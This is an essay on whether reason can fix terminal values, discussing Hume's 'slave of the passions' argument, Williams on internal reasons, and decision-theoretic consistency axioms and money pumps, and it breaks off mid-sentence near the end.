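# Whether reason can settle terminal values, or whether they must be found by introspection or chosen

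## What terminal values are, and what it would mean for reason to fix them

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they value only because it leads to something else they value. Most people want money and dental appointments instrumentally, while pleasure and the welfare of one's children are common candidates for terminal values. Terminal values are also called final ends, final goals or intrinsic desires.

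Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether reasoning can tell a person which terminal values to have. Few doubt that it can correct instrumental values. For example, someone who learns that a shop has closed stops wanting to drive there. On terminal values, Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Schmidtz (2008) quotes this remark at the start of *Choosing Ends*, an essay arguing against it. He notes that the social sciences mostly work on Russell's assumption and take people's ends as given.

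### Means, ends and parts of ends

Schmidtz distinguishes three kinds of ends with the example of waking up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run for the sake of running, the run is a terminal value. If he wants to run for his health, it is an instrumental one. If he wants aerobic exercise, "means" is not quite the right word, because the run is itself the exercise. Schmidtz calls this kind of end constitutive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) draws the same contrast between flicking a switch, which causes a room to light up, and playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of playing the sonata.

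A person can want the same thing in several of these ways at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue for the sake of happiness, but would still choose them "if nothing resulted from them". A rough test for a terminal value, then, is whether a person would still want the thing if it led to nothing else.

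The test can make a terminal value look instrumental when another terminal value outweighs it, as the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). If saving his sister's life would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would weep and let her die. He would still value her life for its own sake, but saving the Earth would matter more to him.

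The traditional way to find terminal values is to keep asking "what for?" In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume asks this of a man who exercises. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. He may also say that he wants health so he can work, works to earn money, and wants money for pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure.

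A person has a point in wanting things as means only if he wants at least one thing for its own sake. If he wants A only for the sake of B, the point of wanting A depends on the point of wanting B. If he wants B only for the sake of C, the point of wanting B depends in turn on the point of wanting C. If the chain never ended, there would be no point in wanting anything in it, and desire would be, in Aristotle's phrase, "empty and vain". A circle has the same problem. A man who eats only in order to work, and works only in order to eat, has no reason to start doing either.

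This doesn't show that every chain ends in the same place, or that a stopping place is permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, so nobody should look for a timeless list of ends. Even if he was right, each chain would still have to stop somewhere whenever someone asked. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is derivative, partly on the ground that nobody could ever know that a thing had value of its own. The entry's reply that some things might have such value even if nobody could know it seems fair.

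The argument shows only that no further end can justify the last link, not that nothing can. Schmidtz concludes that justifying a terminal value must be "a different kind of story" from justifying a means, and tries to give one. Hume thought no such justification existed. Much of the dispute is over whether "nothing supports this" follows from "no further end supports this".

Two chains of questions are also easily confused. Repeatedly asking "What do you want that for?" ends in a fact about a person, while repeatedly asking "What's good about that?" ends in a claim that something is good. The encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value gives an example of the second chain: helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and that, one might say, just is good. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates the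 question of whether someone values a thing as an end from the question of whether the thing has its value in itself or through its relations to other things. In her example, a cook may treasure a gorgeously enamelled frying pan for its own sake, although it would be nothing special if it played no part in anyone's life. "Terminal" describes how the cook values the pan and leaves open where its value comes from.

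### What the mother wanted

English blurs ends and means, since people "want" to save a sister's life and "want" to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky separates them with a very simple model of a decision. It contains a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents a coherent set of preferences), and the probability of each outcome given each action. The sister has pneumonia. Her living has a utility of 1 and her dying a utility of 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The model then scores each action:

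expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of utility × probability given that action

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the chooser gives the penicillin.

Terminal values are part of the utility function. Penicillin is not, so whatever value it has comes from the probabilities of the outcomes it leads to. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from a patient, even though their utility function hadn't changed. Reasoning about facts can therefore fully settle instrumental values once the terminal ones are in place. Likewise, two people who disagree about whether a gun ban would raise or lower crime may share every terminal value.

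The model also helps with an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother who seems to care about her son wants only to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. This is a claim about utility, that outcomes differ in value for her only where her state of mind differs. If the mother then dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher retreats to saying that she did it only for the satisfaction, for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision.

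Yudkowsky replies that the argument makes what programmers call a type error, because it confuses utility, which belongs to outcomes, with expected utility, which belongs to actions. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes the mother values, but ended with the claim that this action ranked highest for her when she chose. That is true of every action the model's chooser takes, selfish or saintly, so it gives no information about the future she was trying to bring about, in which her son lived and she did not.

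An egoist can avoid the error by saying that the outcome the mother valued was one last second of pride, or escape from a lifetime of guilt. Those are outcomes, so the claim is well formed. But if she valued only her own states of mind, she would be indifferent between saving her son and falsely believing that she had saved him. If she were offered a drug that would remove the guilt, she should take it and stay on the pavement. It is hard to believe that many mothers would. So the formal point doesn't refute egoism, but to avoid the error the egoist has to make a claim that could turn out to be false.

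### Wanting, judging and having a reason

Such questions are harder to answer about a living person. In an invented example, a surgeon named Mara says sincerely that she values saving lives for its own sake. Her father always wanted a doctor in the family, and she calls him after every difficult operation. When he is pleased, she is elated for days. When she can't reach him, she feels flat even though her patient has recovered, and she puts it down to tiredness. She may value saving lives for its own sake and enjoy her father's approval as an extra. Or she may want his approval, and saving patients may be her means of getting it. She has never had occasion to find out which.

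Schmidtz also gives the example of a surgeon, Kate, who may want her career as an end in itself or only for the prestige. If she wants it only for the prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon when she stops wanting prestige. We could ask Mara the same question about her father, but her answer would be a prediction about herself, and it might be wrong.

Describing Mara accurately takes four terms, starting with desire and value judgement. On the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A person can have a desire without approving of it. Mara may be disposed to do whatever will please her father while thinking that she ought to have outgrown this years ago. That thought is a value judgement, a belief or verdict that something is good or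 worth wanting. Desires and value judgements can also conflict in everyday cases. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to work on a conference paper.

A preference ranks one option above another. Mara may prefer a post near her father to one where she would save more patients, but nobody could tell why from the preference alone. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something. If a patient will die without surgery, that is a reason to operate. People can be unaware of reasons that apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses Lois, who doesn't know that the fish on her plate contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is hardly irrational if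 she does.

Some philosophers think these things are connected. On one theory, to desire something is to believe it good. Internalists about reasons, as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, hold that a person can have a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motivation they already have. Either theory may be right, but each needs an argument, and nobody could state either one without separate words for the things it connects.

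"Rational" also has two senses. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own attitudes. A woman is structurally irrational if she intends to go to medical school and believes she must sit the entrance exam to get in, but doesn't intend to sit it. We can tell this without knowing whether medicine would suit her. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. Betting one's life savings on a horse is substantively irrational, even if the bet fits the gambler's other plans.

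The gap matters most when a coherent person has a terrible goal. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows which button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are fully coherent. On a theory that derives all reasons from desires, he ought to press it. A critic can say that reason is against him only if some reasons don't depend on anyone's desires.

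Requirements of coherence usually apply to combinations of attitudes, so it is hard for coherence alone to settle whether someone should hold a particular terminal value. The woman in the example can become coherent either by sitting the exam or by giving up on medicine, and coherence doesn't favor one over the other. Philosophers disagree about whether both standards should be called rationality. According to the entry on structural rationality, John Broome reserves the word for coherence. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but whether there are reasons for and against terminal values is a real question however the word is used.

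### Four questions in one

The question "Can reason fix values?" combines at least four questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others.

One question is whether reason determines what is worth wanting. In Mara's case, this means whether saving lives is worth wanting for its own sake, regardless of her psychology, and whether every rational being would have to agree.

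A separate question is whether reasoning can justify an end to someone who has it or is thinking of taking it up. Lives might be worth saving even if no argument could show this to someone who doesn't see it. Conversely, Schmidtz argues that acquiring a new terminal value can serve purposes a person already has. That would justify acquiring it, whatever the end was worth beforehand.

Whether reasoning can change what a person wants is a further question, and it belongs to psychology. Mara might accept a flawless argument that her father's approval is not worth arranging a life around, and still want it just as much. According to the encyclopedia's entry on desire, the philosopher Michael Smith has proposed that believing one would want something if one were rational tends to produce an intrinsic desire for it. The new desire may be intrinsic, but it could instead be constitutive, a way of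 being the rational person one already wanted to be, in which case no terminal value has changed.

The last question is whether reasoning can discover what a person already wants. Yudkowsky thinks that people don't know their own values and can learn them only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology", mostly by asking whether they would still do something if the facts were different. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime isn't a terminal value either, and that they want less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. This is reasoning about a matter of fact, and Russell could have welcomed it. If Mara finished this reasoning, she would know what she values but could still ask whether she should value it.

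It is easy to confuse whether reason can justify an end with whether it can move people to pursue that end. Hume writes that ultimate ends can never "be accounted for by reason", and his example is a man who can give no justification for hating pain. But the same sentence says that such ends "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments", which sounds more like a claim about what moves people.

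Five answers have had serious defenders, and they are not all rivals, because they address different questions. On the Humean view, nature, upbringing and feeling supply a person's ends, and the person can at most find them by introspection and then serve them well. On the Kantian view, reason requires some ends, because simply being a rational agent commits a person to certain ends or principles. Value realists hold that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are, so people discover the right ends as they discover other facts. Others think that people reach their ends by deliberation, working out what a vague aim amounts to or what they would want if they knew more. Still others hold that people choose their ends, and that something becomes a person's terminal value because they commit to it.

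## Hume's argument that reason alone cannot set ends

David Hume argued for the Humean view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he claims that reason and passion, his word for desires and emotions in general, cannot conflict, because reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He was replying to moralists of his time, who often said that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that a good person lets reason win.

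### The arguments of the *Treatise*

Hume's main argument is about what can move people to act:

1. Reason does two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it discovers matters of fact, mostly about what causes what.
2. Relations between ideas never move anyone by themselves.
3. Beliefs about causes and effects don't either. They move a person only if the person already cares about one of the things they connect.
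4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Only something that could move a person by itself can hold back a passion.
6. So reason can't oppose a passion.

Hume's example for the second step is a merchant adding up his accounts. The merchant cares about the total because he wants to pay his debts, and arithmetic didn't give him that desire. The third step extends the point to causes. If a person cared about neither smoking nor cancer, learning that smoking causes cancer would give them no motive to act. The fifth step is that only an opposing motive can stop a motive. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

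He then adds a shorter argument about truth:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it can be false.
2. Something can be false only if it represents the world as being some way.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. So no passion can be contrary to reason.

Hume does let people call a passion "unreasonable" in two loose senses. The passion may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone fears a burglar in an empty house. Or the person may choose means that won't work because they are wrong about causes and effects. In both cases, he says, only the judgement is unreasonable, strictly speaking. Correcting the judgement can still change the passion, as when he stops wanting a fruit because someone convinces him that it tastes bad.

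In the section's most famous sentence, Hume concludes from this that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. Imagine a man with this preference who knows that billions would die and that the scratch would heal in a week. He has no false beliefs about what exists or about what causes what, so his preference is unreasonable in neither sense. He could still be a monster, but on Hume's view he hasn't made a mistake. The same goes for someone who would accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so reason doesn't require selfishness either. Derek Parfit later devised his own cases to show that some preferences are irrational even without a false belief.

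Hume holds that reason never opposes passion, and he explains why so many people think they have felt it do so. Some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are calm. They can direct what a person does for years while producing hardly any feeling, so people know them more by their effects than by sensation. Reasoning is calm too, so people confuse the two. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Whenever someone seems to act on reason alone, a Humean can say that the person acted on a calm passion without noticing it.

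The argument about force also has a gap. In the fruit example, reason ended the longing by removing the belief it depended on, so reason can end some passions without being an opposing force. At most, Hume's conclusion holds for passions that don't depend on a belief, and those are the ones that matter for terminal values.

### Did Hume think reason requires the means?

Most people who call themselves Humeans today are instrumentalists. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines this as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends can't. Some scholars read Hume as the founder of instrumentalism. Others doubt that he accepted even the claim about means. They point out that if no action can be "contrary or conformable to reason", as he writes later in the *Treatise*, then ignoring the means to one's own ends can't be contrary to reason.

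In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith (1988) describes a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. Unless something else he wants counts against the purchase, he seems plainly irrational. Yet all his beliefs may be true, so neither of Hume's two senses of "unreasonable" applies to him. Smith concludes that there must be a rule of practical reason about means, and that Hume was wrong to leave it out. Korsgaard uses the same omission to argue against means-end theories in general.

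The stricter reading seems to fit what Hume wrote. He says that preferring one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good is no more contrary to reason than preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He also writes as if people lose interest in a means as soon as they learn it won't work, which suggests that he saw means-end reasoning as something people just do rather than a standard they could fail to meet. But a modern Humean can add a rule about means and keep the rest of Hume's view, because such a rule doesn't determine which ends people should have.

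### From "is" to "ought"

In the third book of the *Treatise*, Hume applies the argument to morality. He claims that moral views influence what people do, that reason alone cannot, and that moral views therefore don't come from reason alone. The conclusion follows, but both premises are open to doubt. The first can be questioned because someone might sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it.

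Hume ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* with a separate point about logic. He has noticed that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to statements about what people ought to do. "Ought" expresses something new, he says, so these writers should explain how it follows from the earlier statements. For instance, "this operation will save the patient" doesn't entail "the surgeon ought to operate". That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that the surgeon ought to save patients when she can.

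This rules out settling terminal values by deducing them from ordinary facts. But a value realist can agree that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still hold that people know some "oughts" directly, as they know some truths of logic without deducing them from anything else. Hume challenges the realist to find the extra fact. If we examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, we find motives, intentions and actions, but we find the vice only when we look inward and notice our own disapproval. A realist will reply that Hume was looking for the wrong kind of fact. This dispute is about the first step of Hume's main argument, his list of the things reason can discover.

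### Two directions of fit

The weakest premise in the argument about truth is that passions represent nothing. Hume says that his anger, like his being "more than five foot high", doesn't refer to anything else. But people are usually angry at someone, and a father who wants his child to do well has a desire about his child.

Modern Humeans accept that desires are about things, but distinguish them from beliefs by what philosophers call "direction of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's record says butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, because they should change when they don't match the world. Desires are like the shopping list,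 because the person tries to change the world to match them.

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) argues that every motive includes a desire, and its argument has dominated the debate since. Anyone who acts for a motive has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state of mind that the world has to fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, so only a desire can amount to having a goal. This argument supports Hume's conclusion about motivation without relying on his claim that desires represent nothing.

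Smith later tried to replace the metaphor with a definition. Very roughly, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person has a perception of dry weather, while a desire for rain tends to persist and lead the person to try to make it rain. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but stops wanting it when they start losing. The definition could handle the driver's case by requiring that the person trust the perception, but trusting a perception involves believing something, so the definition of belief would be circular.

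These objections are good, but they count more against the definition than against the distinction between beliefs and desires, since people can usually tell the two apart without being able to define either. Smith can no longer, however, rule out by definition alone a state that is both.

John McDowell thinks that some mental states are both beliefs and desires. On his view, a kind person who notices that a friend is lonely may go over and talk simply because of how they see the situation, without a separate desire to do so. Their state, which philosophers sometimes call a "besire", can be true or false, and it also motivates them. Smith replied that no state can have both directions of fit, since it would have to both disappear and persist when the facts contradict it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, shows why this objection fails. If believing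 that racism is wrong also moves people, it moves them to reduce the amount of racism, not to change whether racism is wrong. The state would have to match one fact and motivate people to change another, which is coherent.

Holton thinks Smith is left with an argument from simplicity, that besires explain nothing that beliefs and desires can't. A depressed person may still see that a friend is lonely but feel no inclination to do anything about it, which is also some evidence that the belief and the desire were separate states all along and that only the desire has been lost. McDowell can answer that the depressed person no longer sees the loneliness in quite the same way, and it is hard to know what would settle the disagreement.

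David Lewis found a formal problem for a related thesis, which Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe as the view that rational people desire a thing to the extent that they believe it good. Suppose Ann's desire to move abroad, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals her probability that moving would be good. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that moving would be good and a 0.5 chance that she will move, and she treats the two as unrelated, so there are four equally likely cases. Now she learns that she will move, or that moving would be good, or both. This eliminates the case where she stays and moving would have been bad. Moving is good in two of the three remaining cases, so her desire should be 2/3. Then she learns that she will move, which leaves two cases. Moving is good in one of them, so her desire should drop to 1/2. But in the decision theory Lewis used, an option's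 value is calculated on the assumption that it happens, so learning that it will happen can't change its value.

Hájek and Pettit look for ways around the result. One is to say that what is good depends partly on the person's own state of mind, so the claim Ann is assessing changes as she learns. Whether or not these succeed, the proof is against a precise equation between desire and belief, so it doesn't refute McDowell's claim about kind people, which isn't an equation.

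### Desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel challenged the Humean argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but he distinguished desires that simply come over people, like hunger, from "motivated desires", which people reach "by decision and after deliberation". If someone realises that their heel is on another man's gouty toe and immediately wants to move it, a Humean will say that they already wanted not to hurt people. Nagel held that the realisation can explain the new desire without an older one. If so, the fact that every action involves a desire does not show where that desire came from.

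Smith thinks that ordinary talk can't settle the gouty toe case, and he seems to be right. Nobody in the story mentions a standing desire not to hurt people, but people who had one wouldn't bother to mention it. He also thinks that Nagel was wrong to speak of motives, because a motive involves a goal, so a belief can't be the motive for a desire. But a belief might still explain a desire rationally. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday and that the museum closes on Tuesdays may conclude that it is closed today. The first two beliefs explain the third without being motives for it. Perhaps some beliefs lead rational people to new desires in the same way.

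Smith then describes a rationalist who accepts the Humean view of motivation, on which beliefs move people only with the help of desires, but adds that every fully rational being has certain desires, such as a desire to satisfy the desires of others. On this view, reason alone would never move anyone, as Hume claimed, but it would still require a particular end. So Hume's argument about motivation could be sound without showing that reason cannot settle terminal values.

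A Humean who wants that stronger conclusion needs another premise. Neil Sinhababu supplies one, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. This rules out Nagel's motivated desires, but it doesn't follow from direction of fit, so it needs its own support. Smith never thought that settling one of the two issues would settle the other. Looking back in 2024, he still held that Hume was right about motivation, while defending a form of moral rationalism.

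In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard argued that doubt about whether reason can motivate (motivational scepticism) always depends on doubt about whether reason can give any substantive guidance on what to do (content scepticism). She agreed that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop someone from acting on a reason, just as they can stop someone from accepting a sound proof. So if a supposed reason doesn't move a person, either it isn't a reason or the person isn't fully rational. To know which, we would first have to know what reason requires, which was the original question.

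Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that Korsgaard doesn't explain how reason moves anyone. When reason fails to move someone, she cites grief and rage, but when it succeeds, she says only that the person was rational. Russell compares this to a flame that fails to light something because it is damp. The damp explains the failure, but we might also want to know why flames light dry things. A Humean can at least cite desires to explain what moves people.

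The demand is fair, but the Humean has trouble meeting it too. If a desire is by definition a state that disposes people to act, then saying that a desire moved someone explains about as much as saying that they were rational. Korsgaard's limited conclusion therefore seems correct. The fact that reasons often fail to motivate people doesn't by itself show that reason sets no ends. Her argument doesn't show that reason does set ends either, and she doesn't claim that it does.

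### Gin, petrol and the limits of deliberation

Bernard Williams defended a Humean position that gives reason a much larger role. *Internal and external reasons* (Williams, 1981) distinguishes two readings of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. The internal reading ties reasons to the person's existing motives, while on the external reading the statement can be true whatever those motives are.

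On the simplest internal theory, people have a reason to do whatever will satisfy one of their desires. Williams tests this with a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. The man wants to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it, so the theory could imply that he has a reason to do so. Williams says the man only thinks he has a reason, because his desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief. If he drinks it, we can still explain his action, and he was rational given what he believed. Conversely, a man who wants a Picasso may have a reason to buy a dusty canvas without knowing it, because he doesn't know that Picasso painted it.

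For Williams, a person's reasons come from their motives after correction, and he allows a lot of correction. He later called the process a "sound deliberative route" from the person's existing motives. It includes finding means, working out how to fit several aims into one life, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and making a vague aim definite, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would make one. The starting motives needn't be selfish, or even desires in the everyday sense. They can include loyalties, emotional habits and ways of judging people.

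Imagination counts as well, and it can remove an end. Mara, the surgeon who may be working for her father's approval, could picture the next twenty years of phone calls with him in detail and find that she no longer wants his approval. She would have dropped that end without discovering a better means to anything. Williams says that people also acquire new desires this way, so he rejects the idea that a person's ends are fixed.

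He denies that anyone has a reason that no such route could reach. His example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he thought it over. If the family still say he has a reason to join, they mean it in the external sense.

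Williams argues that a reason must be capable of explaining why someone acts. The truth of the family's claim couldn't by itself explain Owen's enlisting, since it was supposedly true all along while he had no wish to enlist. His coming to believe the claim might explain it. But that helps the family's case only if he came to believe it by thinking correctly, and not because a stirring speech carried him away. So their claim must imply that if he deliberated rationally, he would come to want to join, whatever he wanted before. Williams sees no way for that to be true, because rational deliberation has to start from some existing motive. If one of Owen's motives could lead him to the army, he already had an internal reason to enlist, and if none could, he has nothing to deliberate from.

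Korsgaard replies that Williams assumes too little about the motives people start with. She suggests that every rational being may have the capacity to be moved by pure practical reason, and that this capacity would be among Owen's motives. Williams had considered something similar, a general disposition to do whatever one believes there is reason to do. He answered that this doesn't solve the problem, because we still don't know what Owen would believe if he believed there was a reason.

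A value realist can reply that Owen would believe his family's tradition counts in favour of joining, which isn't a belief about where deliberation would lead him. Williams's argument works only against people who accept his translation of the family's claim into one about rational deliberation. He thinks his opponents must accept it, because otherwise they have no basis for calling Owen irrational. But a realist needn't call him irrational, since people can fail to respond to a reason without being irrational, as the example of Lois's fish showed. The realist does then have to explain how Owen could find out about this reason, because he can't discover it with a test, as Lois could discover the salmonella.

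Williams's own limit is also vague, because he sees "no fixed boundaries" between thinking rationally and being inspired or converted. If a sudden change of heart can count as deliberation, we can rarely be certain that deliberation wouldn't lead someone to a given end, so it is hard to say that they have no reason to pursue it. Williams accepts this vagueness. He notes that when a sick man says he has no interest in his health, we usually still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to get well. If we became certain that he didn't, and that no amount of thought would change his mind, Williams would have us stop saying he has a reason, though we could still call him imprudent.

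## What consistent preferences require, and what they leave open

Hume thought that no preference is contrary to reason, however terrible. Most modern Humeans agree about single preferences but add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) calls people who hold both claims moderate Humeans. An extreme Humean thinks a person can rationally have any combination. Moderate Humeans need to explain which combinations are irrational, and they usually turn to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

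### The utility theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the best-known version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns preferences among gambles with known probabilities, and counts a certain outcome as a gamble with probability 1. L ≽ M means that a person likes gamble L at least as much as gamble M, L ≻ M means that they like it more, and L ~ M means that they are indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a gamble that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are:

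1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p between 0 and 1. In other words, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
4. Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. In other words, mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which is better.

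Independence rests on the idea that if two gambles both give a person N when a coin lands tails, only what happens on heads should affect the choice between them. Completeness is harder to defend as a rule of consistency. Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Reason and Preference* that it makes all alternatives comparable. But someone may be unable to rank a life in music against a life in medicine, even as equals, and it isn't obvious that this person has contradicted themselves.

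According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is derived from the preferences and only describes them, so the person doesn't need to calculate anything or want utility itself.

To see how the numbers come from choices, suppose that Mara, the surgeon from earlier, is considering three posts. She likes a trauma unit best, then a hospital near her father, then an administrative job. We can give the trauma unit a utility of 1 and the administrative job 0. Then we offer her a choice between the hospital near her father for certain and a gamble between the other two. If the gamble gives her a 0.9 chance of the trauma unit, she takes it. If it gives her a 0.7 chance, she takes the certain post. At 0.8 she is indifferent, so the hospital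 near her father has a utility of 0.8:

u(near father) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

This number also constrains how she can rank other gambles. A 50% chance of the post near her father, with the administrative job otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, while a 45% chance of the trauma unit, with the same fallback, has an expected utility of 0.45. If she prefers the first gamble, she has broken one of the axioms.

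We chose the 1 and the 0 ourselves. If we had chosen 212 and 32 instead, the post near her father would have had a utility of 0.8 × 212 + 0.2 × 32 = 176. Once we choose those two numbers, her preferences fix every other outcome's utility in the same way, so we are free to choose only the zero point and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u describes her preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because this changes every expected utility from EU to a × EU + b and keeps their order the same.

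So it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, though we can meaningfully compare differences in utility. On both scales, the difference between the administrative job and the post near Mara's father is four times the difference between that post and the trauma unit. We can't infer from these numbers whether she wants the post near her father for its own sake, or whether she wants anything more intensely than someone else does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. If we have to infer both beliefs and utilities from a person's choices, different pairs of beliefs and utilities can fit the same choices.

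The axioms also allow almost any terminal value. John Rawls imagined a man who lives to count blades of grass. Suppose he ranks gambles by the expected number of blades he will count. Because he is ranking numbers, he can compare any two gambles, and his ranking can't go in a circle. He is indifferent between 500 blades for certain and an even chance of 900 or 100, as continuity requires. Mixing the same third gamble into two options adds the same amount to both, so he satisfies independence. His preferences are consistent, so philosophers who use him as an objection to the Humean view have to find fault with what he wants. Hume's man who would destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger could be just as consistent.

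### Money pumps

A common argument for transitivity, known as the money pump, is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he has $100 and a booking for a mountaineering trip, and would pay $10 to act on any of these preferences. He pays a travel agent $10 to change the booking to Rome, another $10 to cancel and stay at home, and another $10 for a place on the mountaineering trip. He now has the booking he started with, but only $70. After two more rounds he has $10.

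This pump depends on Maurice taking each offer without thinking about the next. If he knows that the agent will make three offers and then stop, he can predict that he would accept the last one and end up in the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he should refuse the second offer. He then pays $10 once and goes to Rome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes another way out, which is to pick one of the three options, plan how to get it and stick to the plan. Defenders of money pumps have designed more elaborate ones for people who think ahead, and some argue that it is irrational to stick to a plan one no longer prefers. Carlsmith doesn't accept that claim, but he admits that plans don't help much against surprises. For example, someone might choose chocolate over vanilla, hear that there is also strawberry, and pay to switch to vanilla.

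Carlsmith mainly asks whether money pumps can justify doing ethics systematically, by looking for general principles that fit one's judgements about particular cases and revising the judgements that don't fit. People who believe in objective moral truths can say that this gets them closer to the truth. Some people who don't believe in such truths hope that money pumps give them another reason to do it, since people with consistent values will at least not waste money. Carlsmith used to like this argument but now finds it weak.

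One of his objections is that the gains are small. Few people ever meet someone like the travel agent, and a person who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking. Another is that becoming consistent means giving something up. If Maurice keeps his first booking, he acts against his preference for Rome over the mountains. If he stops at Rome, he acts against his preference for home over Rome, and if he stops at home, against his preference for the mountains over home. Each of these preferences may matter more to him than the money.

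Carlsmith also thinks that the argument assumes its conclusion. Its supporters want to say that Maurice would get more utility if he were consistent, but he has no utility function until he is. He could become any of several consistent people, and all of them would want the $30, so the money gives him no reason to become one rather than another.

These objections seem right. The money pump does reveal a problem by Maurice's own standards, since he wants money but is disposed to give it away for nothing. But it leaves him to decide how to fix the problem, and it gives the grass counter no reason to change.

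Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity, though logic alone can't establish it, because a person can have circular preferences without contradiction. His own argument uses a person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One gamble gives an even chance of an apple or a pear, and another gives an even chance of an orange or grapes. The first seems better, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. The argument relies on the principle that a gamble is better if we can match each of its prizes with a worse and equally likely prize in the other gamble. Someone who doubts transitivity could reject that principle too, but it looks obvious.

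### Maurice explains himself

Maurice can defend his preferences. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome than climb. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could be climbing. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over climbing, since he regards that choice as cultured.

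If this is how he thinks, "staying at home" covers two outcomes that matter differently to him, and his full ranking is:

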